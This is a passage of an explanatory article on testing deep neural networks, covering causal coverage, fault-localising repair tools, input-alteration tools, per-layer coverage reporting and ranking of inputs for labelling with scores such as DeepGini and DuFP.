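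A test that follows a typical path exactly fills only the top bucket in each of its layers, so a suite can't complete this list by following every path. To fill the bottom buckets, a tester would need images that the network calls "dog" while using almost none of the neurons it normally uses for dogs. Such images would be worth finding because the network's answer is probably wrong, but there may not be any. The criterion is therefore more useful for guiding a search for tests than for deciding when to stop testing.

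Xie and colleagues report that coverage under their criteria differed between test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors, meaning ordinary images that the network gets wrong. This is useful because most studies use only adversarial images. Coverage was also lower for test sets whose answers fell mostly into a few classes.

### Which neurons affect which

Relevance measures how much each neuron contributes to the network's output, but it doesn't show whether one neuron's activation depends on another's. In *CC*, Ji, Ma and Yuan (2023) propose causal coverage, which scores a test suite by the new causal relations it reveals between neurons. Kim and colleagues explain that the method finds these relations with statistical tests of independence.

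Suppose neurons B and C usually rise together. B may affect C, or an earlier neuron, A, may affect both. In such a test, the tester looks only at inputs that give A about the same activation. If B and C no longer move together, A explains the link. If they still do, B may well affect C directly. Sign-sign coverage has no such check, which is why it credited neuron 1 with a change that came from neuron 2 in the earlier example.

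A test suite of very similar images will reveal few causal relations, because a tester can't see whether C depends on B if B hardly varies. Ji and colleagues report that causal coverage did better than earlier criteria in various settings, with moderate overhead. They used real, adversarial and backdoor inputs. Backdoor inputs contain a hidden trigger that makes a tampered network give the answer an attacker wants.

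Causal coverage focuses on connections rather than selecting important neurons, so it doesn't shorten the list by itself. The earlier example network of 10,000 neurons has 9 million pairs in adjacent layers alone. Ji and colleagues use several shortcuts to make the calculation practical.

### Starting from known errors

Neurons that matter for a network's answers in general are not necessarily those "responsible for faulty behaviour", as Kim and colleagues put it. They cite two network repair tools, Arachne and CARE, as examples of work on finding the neurons behind faults. Each tool starts with examples of a network's misbehaviour, looks for the weights or neurons most responsible, and searches for better values for them while trying to keep the network's correct answers.

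CARE chooses which neurons to change by estimating how strongly each one causes the misbehaviour. On networks with a planted backdoor, it cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to less than 1%. It also improved a measure of fairness by about 62% on average, and the repaired networks kept their accuracy. Some faults can therefore be corrected by changing a few neurons, even though most wrong answers have no obvious location. However, *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025) still describes effective debugging and repair as challenging.

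A successful repair doesn't prove that the fault was in the neurons that changed. A driver can correct for a badly aligned wheel by holding the steering wheel at an angle, even though the steering wheel isn't faulty. Similarly, the neurons a repair tool picks may be convenient for correcting an error but a poor guide for testers looking for its cause.

Tests aimed at these neurons may also find the same fault many times. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, argue that many wrong answers share a cause, so they group misclassified images with similar features and count each group as one fault. In their example, a set of ten inputs that produces four wrong answers from four different faults is more useful than another set of ten that produces seven wrong answers, many of them similar.

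If a network's known errors are all photographs taken at night, and a tool traces them to 20 neurons, tests that exercise those neurons will probably find more night photographs that the network gets wrong. If the network also fails on snow scenes for unrelated reasons, the 20 neurons give a tester no reason to try snow scenes. This narrow focus suits a developer who has just changed those neurons and wants many tests of that behaviour to check the repair, but it is a serious drawback when the aim is to find other kinds of error.

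### Important for which inputs?

In ordinary software, a developer can usually say why a function is critical. It may control the brakes, handle payments, or have needed many fixes in the past. A neuron's importance, however, is a statistic computed from a particular set of inputs, and it can be misleading for other inputs.

Adding up relevance over the training data favours neurons that help a little on common inputs. Suppose there are 50,000 training images, and neuron P adds 1 to the winning score on every one. Neuron Q adds 8 on the 100 images taken in fog and nothing on the others. P's total is 50,000 and Q's is 800, so Q will not make the short list, although it may determine the network's output in fog. Untested faults are most likely to remain in rare conditions like this.

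Calculating importance separately for each kind of input solves this problem but makes the list long again. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with small photographs, a path used about 13% of each layer. If 40 typical paths each used a random 13% of the neurons, about 0.4% of the neurons would be on none of them. Real paths overlap much more than random ones because similar images use similar neurons, so a tester could safely ignore a larger share, but that share would still shrink as the tester considered more kinds of input.

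Confining testing also saves different work in a neural network than in ordinary software. A developer who tests only critical functions doesn't have to write or run tests for the others, but every test of a network runs the whole network. Leaving neurons out reduces storage, the time needed to compute scores, and the work a test generator has to do. It doesn't reduce the computation needed to run a test or the work of deciding what the right answer is.

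It is still unclear how many faults a suite misses when it targets only the important neurons, because Gerasimou and colleagues measured how coverage changed when they added altered images, not which faults went undetected. Planted mistakes, which Kim and colleagues recommend for comparing criteria, could be used to measure this. Researchers would build one suite to cover the important neurons and another of the same size to cover all neurons, then count the planted mistakes that only the second suite detects. They would need to plant many kinds of mistake, including some that affect only rare inputs.

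Testers can also limit which parts of an input they change. Duan and colleagues built BayesWarp, a tool that finds the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer and alters only those, up to 60% of the picture. They compared it with tools guided by neurons, allowing each tool 10,000 altered copies of every starting image. On one network for small photographs, BayesWarp found a failure from every starting image, while SUNTest, one of the neuron-guided tools, did so for 65%.

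BayesWarp's advantage over its best rival, NSGen, was much smaller. NSGen also found a failure from every image, and BayesWarp's three versions produced 2% to 15% more failures in total. A failure here means only that the network's answer changed, which is correct if the alteration turned the picture into something else. Because influence is specific to each image, this kind of narrowing avoids a fixed list of neurons. But it would miss any fault that appears only when the background changes, if the background had little influence on the original answer.

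### Is a neuron the right unit?

Listing the important neurons is useful only if the individual neuron is a sensible unit to test. Gerasimou and colleagues compare neurons to functions, each with a distinct job. Yuan and colleagues disagree and treat the layer as the basic unit, for the reasons described earlier.

Recent research on language models gives some support to the comparison with functions. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers also report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts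 at once.

If the same is true of other networks, developers could interpret gaps in coverage. For example, a report might show that no test has activated the neuron for bicycles, and a developer could add a test with a bicycle or decide that the network will never encounter one. The coverage criteria would need changes, though. Neuron coverage sets one objective per neuron, but a neuron with one role for positive activations and another for negative ones needs two. And a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once might still contribute different ones on different inputs, so a single test could leave one of its roles untested.

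Even if we knew what each neuron does, we would not know which combinations cause errors, such as the nose and the colour red in the clown example. Xie and colleagues' smallest paths contained about 9% of each layer on average, even at a lower setting of 70%, so a simple decision can depend on many neurons together.

### Reporting each layer separately

Kim and colleagues advise reporting coverage for each layer separately, which is a less drastic way to focus on part of a network. Ordinary coverage tools similarly give separate figures for each file, class and function. Developers can then concentrate on the layers they think matter, and gaps in one layer are not hidden in a total that another layer dominates, as they were with NLC.

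Gerasimou and colleagues' results for LeNet-5, another network that recognizes digits, show how much the figures can differ. The second suite in the table contains the test images plus copies with noise added to the most relevant pixels.

| Layer | Coverage by the test images | Coverage with the noisy copies added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Second | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Third | 37.0% | 44.2% |
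| Fourth | 35.8% | 43.4% |

On LeNet-4, the same test images reach 33.9% coverage on the first layer and 86.0% on the third. A team that reports only one layer could pick the one with the best score, so it should name the layer before measuring. Gerasimou and colleagues recommend the next-to-last layer, where neurons respond to more meaningful features than the edges and simple shapes that early layers detect.

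The larger suite does better on every layer here because it contains the smaller one. Two unrelated suites may each do better on a different layer, which is the drawback of separate figures mentioned earlier. Kim and colleagues think a single total could still work if testers first put the layers on a common scale.

### Ranking inputs when labels are the main cost

Often the team already has plenty of inputs, such as a million photographs from cars on the road, and the expensive part is paying people to label them. It can then skip test objectives altogether and label the inputs that the network is most likely to get wrong. DeepGini, a widely used method, scores each input from the probabilities that the network gives to the possible classes:

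score = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities)

If the network's output probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the DeepGini score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the score is 0.655, so a person should label the second input first. DeepGini uses only these probabilities and needs no data from inside the network. In a 2022 replication, Weiss and Tonella confirmed that DeepGini beats ranking by neuron coverage, but found that simpler scores, such as the highest probability alone, work just as well.

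All these scores can fail when a network is confidently wrong. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DuFP, a method meant to catch such cases by comparing each input's activations in the next-to-last layer with those of the training data. DuFP combines two scores. The first is high if, judging by nearby training examples, a rival class is nearly as likely as the predicted one. The second is high if the predicted class has few training examples nearby, even if no rival class is close.

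Each ranking received a score for how early it placed the errors, with random order scoring about 50 and higher scores being better. On ordinary photographs of clothes, DuFP scored 87.5, DeepGini 83.7 and the best of four coverage-based rankings 50.7. On a mixture of ordinary and adversarial small photographs, DeepGini fell to 49.6, no better than chance, and DuFP reached only 55.6. DuFP came first in 14 of 18 settings and second in the other four. The other recent methods did not consistently beat the simple scores.

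DuFP's results suggest that a single late layer can hold enough information to help rank inputs, although the gain over methods that ignore the network's internals is modest. A ranked list can also fill up with inputs that reveal nearly the same error, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues choose inputs that have uncertain predictions and differ from one another. In their experiments, this exposed up to 4 percentage points more of the estimated faults than the next-best method. Neither approach determines when to stop testing, and a team still needs a representative sample to estimate how often the network fails.
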